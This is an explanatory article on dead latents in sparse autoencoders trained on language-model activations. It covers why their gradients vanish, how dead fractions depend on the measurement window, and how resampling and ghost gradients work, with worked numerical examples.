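# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders: why they arise and how to prevent or revive them

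## What a dead latent is and why it stays dead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The SAE rebuilds each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent (papers also say "feature" or "neuron"), and the full set of latents is the dictionary. A dead latent has stopped activating on any input, so it takes up memory and computation but contributes nothing to the reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that roughly 65% were dead at the end of training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that up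 to 90% of latents died when they applied no remedy, which made reconstruction substantially worse.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers decompose activations because single neurons are poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as few of the concepts are active at once. Each combination is a direction in activation space, and there are more such directions than dimensions. An SAE is meant to recover these directions, so its dictionary is usually much wider than its input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to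 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

Write $x$ for an activation vector and number the latents $i = 1, \dots, n$. Latent $i$ has an encoder row $w_i$, an encoder bias $b_i$ and a decoder column $v_i$, and all latents share one further bias vector $b$. The SAE computes

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i v_i .$$

The pre-activation $z_i$ is a score for how well the input matches latent $i$. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero, and what survives is the activation $f_i$. The decoder then adds up the columns $v_i$, each weighted by its activation, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. (Some designs leave out the subtraction of $b$ at the input.) Training adjusts all of these weights by gradient descent to reduce

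$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f),$$

where the first term is the squared length of the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, and $S$ is a penalty on using too many latents, with strength $\lambda$.

Most dictionaries in the literature enforce sparsity in one of three ways. The oldest combines a ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, with an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. The penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as with the number of active latents, so training makes all activations too small and the reconstruction suffers. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) set out to remove this side effect. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active, by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder columns. To prevent this, designers hold the columns at unit length or multiply each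 activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from earlier work on autoencoders, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the average number of active latents, L0, is $k$. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i > 0$, with $f_i = z_i$ above the threshold and zero below it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it with a penalty that counts the active latents directly. This count is flat except where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient for the threshold. They instead use an approximate gradient, which is nonzero only when a pre-activation falls inside a narrow band around $\theta_i$.

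### Why the gradient vanishes

Take the ReLU design with the L1 penalty and differentiate the loss on a single input. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2 f_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = (\lambda - 2\, e \cdot v_i)\,\sigma'(z_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, e \cdot v_i)\,\sigma'(z_i)\,(x - b).$$

The slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. So on any input where $z_i < 0$, the activation $f_i$ is zero, the slope is zero, and all three gradients are zero. The bracket $(\lambda - 2\, e \cdot v_i)$ is the interesting casualty. It measures whether turning the latent up would lower the loss, and the zero slope wipes it out. Training averages gradients over a batch of inputs, and an average of zeros is zero. If $z_i$ is negative on every input in the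 data, no batch will move the latent's encoder row, encoder bias or decoder column. (Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average of past gradients, so the weights coast for a few steps after the last activation and then stop.)

The bracket also shows one way a latent can die. When the residual has little left along $v_i$ ($e \cdot v_i < \lambda/2$), the bracket is positive and gradient descent lowers $b_i$. If other latents already reconstruct what this one would, $b_i$ can keep falling until no input activates the latent.

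With TopK and JumpReLU, the slope is also zero, because a small change in a pre-activation outside the top $k$, or below the threshold, leaves the output at zero. JumpReLU is a partial exception, since its threshold can still move if some input puts the pre-activation inside the narrow band. In every design that subtracts $b$ at the input, live latents also keep training this shared bias. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that the bias's movement can slowly lift a dead latent's pre-activation back above zero. Nothing else in the formula for $z_i$ can change, because the larger model is frozen and its activations are fixed.

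For a two-dimensional example, let $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and let the data be two inputs, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. Latent 1 has encoder row and decoder column $(1, 0)$ and zero bias. It reconstructs the first coordinate exactly and misses the second, leaving residuals of $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. Latent 2 has encoder row and decoder column $(0, 1)$, which is the missing direction, but its encoder bias is $-4$. Its pre-activations are $1 - 4 = -3$ and $3 - 4 = -1$, so it is off on both inputs. On the second input the bracket equals $1 - 2 \cdot 3 = -5$, so a small activation would reduce the loss by about five times its size. But the activation function has zero slope at both pre-activations, so latent 2 receives no gradient and stays as it is however long training runs.

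The direction of latent 2 was already right, so we now change only its bias, from $-4$ to $-2$. The pre-activations become $-1$ and $1$, and the latent activates on the second input with strength 1. The residual there falls to $(0, 2)$ and the bracket is $1 - 2 \cdot 2 = -3$. The gradient is $-3$ on the bias and $(-3, -9)$ on the encoder row. One step of size 0.01 moves the bias to $-1.97$ and the row to $(0.03, 1.09)$, which raises the pre-activation on that input from 1 to 1.33. From here the latent improves on its own.

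A latent can also die with a positive pre-activation. Consider the same two inputs, but with TopK at $k = 1$ and both biases set to zero. If latent 1 has the encoder row $(1, 1)$, its pre-activation is 4 on both inputs. Latent 2, with row $(0, 1)$, has pre-activations of 1 and 3. These are positive but always smaller than latent 1's, so latent 2 always outputs zero and receives no gradient. Simon and colleagues call this dead-by-TopK, and they call the always-negative case dead-by-ReLU. A dead-by-TopK latent can return when another latent's pre-activation falls. If training shrinks latent 1's row to $(0.7, 0.7)$, its pre-activation on the second input drops to 2.8, and latent 2 becomes active there with its own weights unchanged. A latent whose pre-activation is always negative cannot return this way.

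Raising $k$ should then revive latents that only rank too low. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical document retrieval, reports that in dictionaries of 9,216 latents trained on Gemini embeddings (vectors that summarize a text), 29% of latents were dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$. These figures fit the prediction, but they are only suggestive because the study did not sort dead latents by cause.

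### Counting the dead

No one can run an SAE on every possible input, so in practice "dead" means silent over a stated amount of data, called the inactivity window. The window varies widely. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of training, and Gao and colleagues adopted that figure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that trains SAEs on artificial data whose true directions are known, uses 1 million samples. Simon and colleagues assume 100,000 samples in their formulas for how many latents start out dead.

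A latent's density, $p$, is the fraction of tokens on which it activates. If activations are independent, the probability that a live latent never activates in a window of $N$ tokens is $(1 - p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. The table gives this probability, which is the chance of wrongly classifying the latent as dead.

| Window | Used by | Active once in 100,000 | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million |
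|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 million | *SynthSAEBench* | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10 million | Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | about 0 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 102 million | Bricken and colleagues | about 0 | about 0 | under 0.01% |

Real activations cluster, because a text that mentions a rare subject once tends to mention it again. This makes long gaps between activations more likely than the table implies.

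Dead fractions measured over windows of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose a fifth of a dictionary's latents activate once per million tokens on average and the rest activate often. About 18% of the dictionary will look dead over 100,000 tokens, but practically none of it will over 10 million, even though the SAE is the same. A dead fraction from a short window may still be accurate, if the latents it counts really never activate, but you can't tell from the figure alone.

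Windows stated in training steps are also hard to compare, because the number of tokens per step varies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) flags units after 100 inactive steps in its GPT-2 runs and after 1,000 in its Mistral runs. A hundred steps would be about 0.8 million tokens at Bricken and colleagues' batch size and about 13 million at the 131,072 tokens per batch that Gao and colleagues mostly used. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the data. *Explanations that Transfer* counts a latent as dead if it activates on neither the training corpus nor the training queries, but such a latent could still respond to other documents.

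Many remedies act on the latents that count as dead over the window, either by resetting them or by adding a loss term for them, so a short window can cause training to overwrite a latent that was slowly learning something rare. Bricken and colleagues expect language models to contain many rare concepts, and expect an SAE to have more trouble finding them because they appear so seldom in training. Over the 8 billion vectors in their runs, a latent that activated once per million vectors would still have activated about 8,000 times and received a gradient each time.

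An extremely rare latent still gets a gradient now and then, while a dead one gets none from the reconstruction loss. Rare latents aren't necessarily useful, though. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents, active about once in ten million tokens, that were almost all uninterpretable and that they considered effectively dead. *SynthSAEBench* reports that in SAEs with a variant of TopK that picks the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, the number of apparently dead latents rose when only 15 were active per input, even with an added loss meant to revive them. These latents did still activate, but far too rarely for the detection window to catch. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training having settled into a poor solution, which is a different fault from a missing gradient and may need a different repair.

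### The price of a live latent

Templeton and colleagues note that, with other settings fixed, the compute for an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Dead latents save little of this compute, because the encoder must still calculate every latent's pre-activation on every token. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive latents in the decoder and in most of the gradient calculation, and the encoder step was much of the compute that remained.

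A simple way to express the waste is the cost per live latent. If a training run costs $C$, the dictionary has $n$ latents and a fraction $d$ of them are dead at the end, then

$$\text{cost per live latent} = \frac{C}{n(1 - d)} .$$

Now suppose a remedy multiplies the cost by $r$ and changes the dead fraction to $d'$. The new figure is $rC / (n(1 - d'))$, which is lower than the old one only if

$$\frac{1 - d'}{1 - d} > r .$$

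In words, the remedy pays only if it raises the live fraction by a larger factor than it raises the cost.

If a dictionary of 1 million latents takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train and half of the latents die, training takes 2 GPU-hours per thousand live latents. A remedy that adds 10% to the compute, about what Gao and colleagues report for their added loss, lowers that figure only if more than 55% of the latents end up live. At 80% live, it falls to 1,100 / 800, or about 1.4 GPU-hours per thousand. If only 5% of the latents were dead to begin with, the same remedy could not lower the figure, because reviving all of them would increase the number of live latents by only about 5%. A remedy that adds 10% to the compute can lower the figure only when more than about 9% of the latents would otherwise be dead.

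The measure depends on the window used to compute $d$, and it counts a latent that activates once in ten million tokens on nothing in particular as fully as any other live latent. It can also favour training a smaller dictionary. If training 500,000 latents takes 500 GPU-hours and 10% die, the measure is about 1.1 GPU-hours per thousand live latents. That is better than the repaired dictionary above, but it leaves only 450,000 live latents instead of 800,000. Someone looking for rare concepts might accept more compute per live latent to get the larger dictionary.

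### Older forms of the problem

Unused units were a known problem in machine learning well before SAEs. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a dead ReLU neuron as one whose parameters get zero gradient on all the data, and Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, argue that units can die however the weights are initialized. In vector quantization, a network replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, attribute unused entries to the encoder changing during training, while entries that no input selects get no update and fall behind. In classical dictionary learning, the learned directions are called atoms, and they can also go unused. Irofti, in *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, observed that an atom never came back into use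 once it had dropped out. Replacing such atoms with the worst-reconstructed training example roughly halved the error in a 512-atom dictionary of image patches, while random replacements cut it by about a third.

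## Resampling in Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023

Bricken and colleagues adapted atom replacement to SAEs. Their method, resampling, overwrites a dead latent with the direction of an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. They developed it on a one-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models). The layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, whose 512 ReLU neurons process each token separately. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained SAEs on the outputs of the 512 neurons. A model this small takes little compute to study, and it probably represents few enough concepts for a modest dictionary to cover them.

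Anthropic's researchers collected training data for the SAEs by running 40 million passages through the model and keeping the activations on 250 tokens from each. They trained for 1 million steps on about 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors, using none of them twice. The SAEs combine a ReLU with an L1 penalty, hold the decoder columns at unit length and subtract the shared bias $b$ from the input. The dictionary they analysed most closely, A/1, has 4,096 latents.

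### The procedure

Resampling happens four times, all in the first tenth of training:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list every latent that has not activated in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Run the current SAE on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs and record its loss $\ell(x)$ on each.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to $\ell(x)^2$.
4. Point the latent's decoder column at that input: $v_i = x / \lVert x \rVert$.
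5. Give the encoder row the same direction but a small length, $w_i = 0.2\, s\, x / \lVert x \rVert$, where $s$ is the average length of the live latents' encoder rows. Set the encoder bias $b_i$ to zero.
6. Clear the Adam optimizer's running averages for every weight that changed.

Because step 3 squares the loss, an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn. The zero bias in step 5 restores the gradient because the latent then activates on any input for which $w_i \cdot (x - b)$ is positive, which normally includes the input used to reinitialize it.

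The factor of 0.2 keeps the new latent from disturbing the others. Suppose that $b$ is negligible and $s = 1$, and write $c$ for the factor. On its own starting input the latent activates with strength $c \lVert x \rVert$ and adds $cx$ to the reconstruction, so the squared error becomes

$$\lVert e - cx \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 - 2c\, e \cdot x + c^2 \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

Adding $cx$ to the reconstruction of an input $x$ with residual $e$ reduces the squared error only if $e \cdot x > \tfrac{c}{2} \lVert x \rVert^2$. At $c = 1$, the residual would have to contain more than half of the input, which is rare once the SAE works at all, whereas at $c = 0.2$ it only needs to contain more than a tenth. A smaller $c$ also limits the damage on other inputs that happen to activate the latent.

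Step 6 probably matters little here because, with Adam's usual settings, the running averages decay almost to zero over 12,500 steps without activation. It matters more in schemes that have a short inactivity window or also reset latents that still activate occasionally.

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable, compared with either no resampling or giving dead latents new random weights. They published no figures for these comparisons, and they describe the evidence for their training choices in general as anecdotal, because they made the changes, which interact, at different times. In the finished A/1 dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents (4%) were dead over 100 million vectors. Without a matching run that left out resampling, that figure can't be credited to the method.

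Latents that die after step 100,000 are not revived, even though training continues for another 900,000 steps. Bricken and colleagues list too many training steps among the causes of death, along with a high learning rate, small batches and repeated data. But they also found that each round of resets made the loss jump, and that resetting too often made training diverge. A jump would be expected when many latents start with a zero bias at the same time. If 1,000 new latents each activate on 2% of inputs, the average input suddenly receives 20 extra contributions that the live latents have not adjusted to.

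### The latents that resampling misses

Resampling acts only on latents that never activate during its inactivity window, so it misses many useless latents that activate rarely. In A/1, another 292 latents, 7% of the dictionary, activated on fewer than one vector in a million. These belong to the uninterpretable cluster mentioned in the previous section, which Bricken and colleagues call the ultralow density cluster. In a histogram of latent densities for one of their dictionaries, this cluster forms a peak near 1 in 10 million, separate from a peak near 1 in 100,000 where almost all latents are interpretable. A latent at the lower-density peak activates about ten times in the window's 102 million vectors, so the procedure counts it as live and does not resample it.

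Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work and found a much larger cluster of rarely active latents. His *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on 2 billion tokens of activations from a different one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. His first attempts used too strong an L1 penalty, and almost every latent died. He found no truly dead latents in the SAE he released, but about 60% activated on fewer than 1 input in 10,000, and these didn't look interpretable.

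These rare latents contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Nanda replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's output and measured how well the language model still predicted text, on a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them untouched scores 100%. The full dictionary scored 92%, and removing the nearly 10,000 rare latents lowered the score to 91%. With so many latents contributing so little, each useful one took about two and a half times the resources it would have taken in a fully used dictionary.

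Nanda's 60% is not directly comparable with A/1's 4% dead and 7% very rare. His cutoff is a hundred times higher than the one Bricken and colleagues used, and many latents from the interpretable peak in their histogram would fall below it. His dictionary was also four times as wide as A/1, and Anthropic later wrote that most latents in its own very wide dictionaries were in the cluster. Nanda suspected that the cause was his simpler resampling method, which every 120 million tokens gave random new weights to any latent that activated on fewer than 1 input in 100,000. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and no one has measured their effects separately.

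Nearly all the rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, where 1 means identical directions, and a single input activated 95% of them. Their decoder columns varied widely in direction. When Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random start, its rare latents shared almost the same encoder direction as the first SAE's, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. He could not work out what the direction represented. It did not match the average activation or the main directions of variation in the data, and the texts that activated it most had no evident theme. He then trained an SAE whose weights had to stay orthogonal to that direction, but it formed another cluster of rare latents that shared a new direction.

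### Why they share a direction

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents were still dying. A latent receives a gradient only when it activates, so it changes more slowly as it activates less often. The best encoder row for a useless latent is one that makes it activate on almost no inputs, and every useless latent should drift towards that same row. If several such rows exist, latents kept away from one would drift towards another, as happened in the orthogonal run.

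In February 2024, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan published a more specific account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. They found that the encoder rows of the rare latents put almost all their weight on a small number of the language model's neurons, which are only weakly active over the whole dataset. Nearly all the other latents had similar weights on those neurons, but the live ones also had large weights on other neurons.

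Their explanation combines the L1 penalty with the subtraction of $b$ at the encoder's input, and the gradient formula from the previous section shows how this would work. When latent $i$ activates, the gradient on its encoder row is $(\lambda - 2\, e \cdot v_i)(x - b)$. If the decoder column $v_i$ doesn't point in a useful direction, $e \cdot v_i$ is close to zero on average, leaving only the penalty term, $\lambda (x - b)$. Each training step then subtracts a small multiple of $x - b$ from the row.

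On most neurons, each step works against whatever made the latent activate, so the weights there shrink towards zero. But on a weakly active neuron $j$, $x_j - b_j$ has nearly the same value, $c_j$, on every input. Every step pushes the weight $w_{ij}$ towards the opposite sign from $c_j$, so the pushes add up. They are the same for every useless latent, so the rows all end up pointing along $-c$, which works like a lower bias. If 100 such neurons each have $c_j = -0.2$ and the latent gives each a weight of 0.1, together they lower its pre-activation by 2 on every input.

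The gradient on a decoder column is $-2 f_i\, e$, which depends on the residuals of the few inputs that activate the latent. The columns are therefore not all pushed in the same direction, and they unsurprisingly stay scattered.

Only part of this account rests on measurement. Anthropic observed where the encoder weights lie, and says it confirmed some of the account's implications on larger models. It calls the claim that the rare latents never found a useful decoder direction a hypothesis, and it infers the role of the subtracted bias from the architecture. The note doesn't describe the obvious test, which is to train an SAE without the subtraction and see whether the encoder rows still line up. Anthropic nonetheless treats the cause of the shared direction as identified, and concludes that what remains is the L1 penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction.

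The account seems to explain the shared direction well. It also fits a detail that puzzled the reader of Nanda's post, who checked the encoder biases of the rare latents and did not find them more negative than those of the other latents. If weights on quiet neurons can have the same effect as a negative bias, the bias itself need not fall much.

It is less certain that the rare latents are dying. Bricken and colleagues did find that longer training turned more of their ultralow density latents into fully dead ones. But in Nanda's run, the rare latents became more active from about 1.6 billion tokens. They rose above 1 in 100,000, the frequency below which his code reset latents, and by the end most were active on between 1 input in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. A bug had let his decoder columns drift away from unit length, which may have affected this. An L1 penalty also can't fully explain rare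 latents in general, since the barely active latents in *SynthSAEBench* arose in SAEs without one. They were most common in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries of increasing width at once.

If the February account is right, it gives a reason to start new latents from data. A column that points at a badly reconstructed input has a positive $e \cdot v_i$ on that input from the start, which can outweigh the penalty and pull the latent up. A random column lacks this initial advantage, so the penalty can push the latent down before the column gains it. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that data-based resets beat random ones. It also agrees with the size of Nanda's cluster, but that comparison involves too many differences to be strong evidence.

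### Wide dictionaries

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the dead fraction grows with dictionary size, and that very large dictionaries could easily be more than 50% dead even with resampling. At 50%, the compute per live latent doubles, which Anthropic gave as a reason to switch to ghost gradients, an added loss for dead latents. The note gives no dictionary sizes or curves, so it's hard to say at what size resampling stops being good enough.

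If half of a dictionary of 131,072 latents is dead at a reset, the procedure must draw more than 65,000 starting points from 819,200 inputs, heavily favouring those reconstructed worst. Many of the new latents will likely start out nearly identical and activate on the same inputs. Together they would then overshoot the residual they were meant to reconstruct, and the resulting gradients would push them back down.

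Resampling also doesn't remove the cause of death. Simon and colleagues group it with later methods that add a loss for dead latents, because all of them treat death as a problem of training dynamics and try to free latents that are stuck. If the penalty or the data killed a latent the first time, it can do so again, and no resampling happens after step 100,000 to revive it.

### Resampling in 2026

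Resampling is still used, mostly as a routine step in studies of other topics. It is easy to add and needs no extra loss term. Three papers from 2026 apply it to TopK SAEs, and each modifies the procedure.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compares how different AI models represent the same images and texts, using dictionaries of up to 16,384 latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tests dictionaries in which each decoder column may use only a few fixed dimensions, which saves storage. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a model that predicts events in patients' medical records.

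| Scheme | When it resets latents | Which latents it resets | Where the new direction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Four times, in the first tenth of training | Silent for 12,500 steps | An input, drawn by squared loss |
| Nanda | Every 120 million tokens | Active on fewer than 1 input in 100,000 | Random weights |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Every 2,500 steps, except in the last fifth of training | Silent since the last check | The residual of an input drawn uniformly |
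| Mendoza-Smith | Every 1,000 steps of 5,000, unless over 80% are dead | Active fewer than 5 times in 256,000 samples | The largest residual in the current batch |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Checks every 500 steps of 10,000 | Silent for 1,000 steps | The highest-loss inputs in the current batch |

Two of the three now aim new latents at the residual, the part of the input that live latents don't reconstruct, instead of at the whole input. This is sensible because live latents already capture much of even a poorly reconstructed input, so a latent that points at the whole input partly duplicates them.

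Later work has kept the small encoder row with less justification. Bangachev and colleagues give the new row a length of 0.1, which is harmless in a ReLU SAE. In a TopK SAE, however, a short row makes the latent less likely to rank among the $k$ largest, so it may stay dead. Mendoza-Smith avoids this because his encoder rows are always copies of the unit-length decoder columns. If the existing reconstruction is orthogonal to the residual and the column can use every dimension, a full-length row gives the latent an activation of $\lVert e \rVert$, the residual's length, on its starting input. This is exactly the activation needed to cancel the reconstruction error.

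The papers also differ in how they treat rare latents. Mendoza-Smith's threshold of five activations catches nearly dead latents as well as fully dead ones. Bangachev and colleagues reset only silent latents, but after training they discard any latent that activates on fewer than 1 in 100,000 data points because they consider it probably noise.

The window in Sainsbury and colleagues carries the opposite risk. It lasts 1,000 steps at 16 patients per step, so it covers 16,000 patients. A latent that perfectly detects a condition affecting one patient in 20,000 would still have about a 45% chance of never activating in that window, and the procedure would then overwrite it.

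Only Mendoza-Smith's results show how many latents end up dead. On a layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, an ordinary dictionary of 4,096 latents ended with 0.6% dead, and his restricted dictionaries ended with 0.1% to 0.7%. A control dictionary, which sorted the columns into separate blocks of dimensions, ended with 6.2% dead under the same resampling rule, so the design of the dictionary still made a large difference. The conditions were also easy, because 64 of the 4,096 latents were active on each token. The average latent therefore activated on one token in 64, far more often than latents in the wide dictionaries where resampling worked less well.

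He doesn't explain his rule that switches resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead. A plausible reason is how the method picks starting points. Read literally, it gives every dead latent the largest residual in a batch of 256, so in an ordinary dictionary all the reset latents would start as copies of one another. Overwriting four-fifths of a dictionary that way could do more harm than good. The cutoff prevents this, but it also means that the runs with the most dead latents get no resampling.

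## Ghost gradients: a rescue method adopted and dropped, 2024

Resampling moves a dead latent once and then trains it with the ordinary loss. Ghost gradients instead add a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient at every training step, so that they can gradually become active again. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed the method in January 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and reported that it worked significantly better than resampling. Other researchers adopted it within weeks, but by April Anthropic had stopped using it.

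### The algorithm

Each training step first computes the residual $e$ and the squared error $\lVert e \rVert^2$ as usual. It then turns to the set $D$ of latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens:

1. Run the SAE again with only the latents in $D$, and replace the ReLU with an exponential, so that $g_i = \exp(z_i)$. Their combined output is $G = \sum_{i \in D} g_i v_i$.
2. Multiply $G$ by $\alpha = \lVert e \rVert / (2 \lVert G \rVert)$, which makes it half as long as the residual.
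3. Compute the squared error between the residual and this output, $\lVert e - \alpha G \rVert^2$.
4. Multiply that error by $\beta = \lVert e \rVert^2 / \lVert e - \alpha G \rVert^2$, which makes it equal to the ordinary squared error.
5. Add the result to the total loss.

The gradient calculation holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constant at their current values, even though they depend on the weights. Anthropic's description doesn't specify whether the residual is also held constant. The formulas below assume that it is, so the live latents' weights get no gradient from the added term.

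The shared bias $b$ does not belong in $G$, because the ordinary reconstruction already contains it. *A note on ghost grads*, a short online clarification of the method, reports that more than one implementation included it. With $b$ in $G$, dead latents would learn to reconstruct something closer to $e - b$ than to $e$, and part of their output would cancel the bias.

### How the added loss revives a latent

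For a dead latent, the gradients of the added term are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} = -2\beta\,\alpha g_i\; v_i \cdot (e - \alpha G), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v_i} = -2\beta\,\alpha g_i\,(e - \alpha G).$$

The encoder bias gets the gradient on $z_i$ directly, and the encoder row gets it multiplied by $x - b$. The ReLU's slope is zero for a dead latent, but the exponential's slope is $g_i$ itself, which is always positive, so a dead latent can increase its output only by raising its pre-activation.

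Step 2 ensures that increasing the output usually lowers the loss, because half of the residual remains even if $G$ points exactly along it. The next training step recomputes $\alpha$ and scales the output back to half the residual's length, so the upward push continues until the latent activates and leaves $D$.

This works only because $\alpha$ is treated as a constant. If the gradient passed through it, raising every dead latent's pre-activation by the same amount would leave $\alpha G$ unchanged. Training could then shift output from one dead latent to another but could not raise all their pre-activations together. Letting the gradient pass through $\beta$ would be worse, because the added term would equal $\lVert e \rVert^2$ whatever the dead latents output, so they would get no gradient.

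In the earlier example with inputs $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, latent 2, with direction $(0, 1)$ and bias $-4$, was stuck at pre-activations of $-3$ and $-1$. On the second input, the residual is $(0, 3)$, so $\alpha G$ is $(0, 1.5)$ and leaves $(0, 1.5)$ unexplained. The squared error is 2.25 and the ordinary error is 9, so $\beta = 4$. The gradient on the pre-activation is $-2 \cdot 4 \cdot 1.5 \cdot 1.5 = -18$. The same calculation on the first input, where the residual is $(0, 1)$, gives $-2$.

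Averaged over the two inputs, the gradient is $-10$ on the bias and $(-12, -28)$ on the encoder row. One step of size 0.01 moves the bias to $-3.9$ and the row to $(0.12, 1.28)$. The pre-activation on the second input becomes $0.12 + 3.84 - 3.9 = 0.06$. The latent is now active on that input, so the ordinary loss can train it.

A latent with a badly aimed decoder column takes longer to revive. Suppose latent 2's column were $(1, 0)$, at a right angle to the residual. On the second input, the gradient on its pre-activation would be $+3.6$, which pushes the latent further from activating, but its column would turn about 4 degrees towards the residual in one step of the same size. In general, the net push on the dead latents' pre-activations is upward only when the angle between $G$ and $e$ is less than 60 degrees. Random columns in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles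 to any given residual, so the method will often have to turn dead latents' columns before it raises their pre-activations. This is probably good, since a latent that revives with a useless column is likely to die again.

### What it cost

Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and that the resulting SAEs performed as well as or better than resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The note gives no figures for either claim.

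It estimated that ghost gradients take roughly twice the compute, which can be worthwhile only if more than half of the dictionary would otherwise be dead. Very large dictionaries trained with resampling could already have that many dead latents, so Anthropic argued that training a smaller dictionary with ghost gradients often took less compute.

If resampling left 60% of a dictionary of 1 million latents dead, 400,000 would be live. The same compute would train a dictionary of 500,000 latents with ghost gradients, which would have 100,000 more live latents if none of them died. If resampling left only 40% dead, the larger dictionary would have more live latents, with 600,000.

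Google DeepMind's interpretability team later measured a smaller slowdown. Each training step took 50% longer because the decoder has to run twice, but total training time rose by about 25% or less, since loading the data took about as long as the gradient steps. When training takes 1.5 times as long, ghost gradients can be worthwhile if at least a third of the latents would otherwise die; at 1.25 times, the threshold is a fifth. The team also found that switching ghost gradients off partway through training did little harm, which would reduce the added training time further.

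### The bug that improved the loss

A month after the announcement, Anthropic reported a bug in its implementation. For an unspecified number of steps at the start of training, the code had marked every latent as dead and applied the added loss to all of them. Removing the bug made the results worse, as measured by the ordinary training loss without the ghost term, so the bug had helped the SAE.

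The same update reported that ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer language models, but that the first experiments on larger models showed little difference. Anthropic also wrote that it did not understand well why or when the method helped. The results on larger models undercut the January argument, which was about the very large dictionaries that such models need.

Google DeepMind's replication in April 2024 produced a likely explanation for the bug's benefit. The team trained SAEs on MLP neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between layers), in models ranging from a one-layer model to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They compared how much of the language model's performance was preserved at a given L0 when the SAE's output replaced the original activations. The original ghost loss kept latents alive and beat training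 with no remedy, but it typically did worse than resampling.

When working through the gradient, the team noticed that each dead latent's share grows as the number of dead latents falls. The formula above shows this effect, which arises because step 2 fixes the length of the combined output. A single dead latent supplies all of that length. If there are 10,000 with equal activations, each supplies a ten-thousandth of it when their columns point the same way, or a hundredth when their columns are at right angles to one another. The last few dead latents in a wide dictionary therefore get by far the strongest gradients, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

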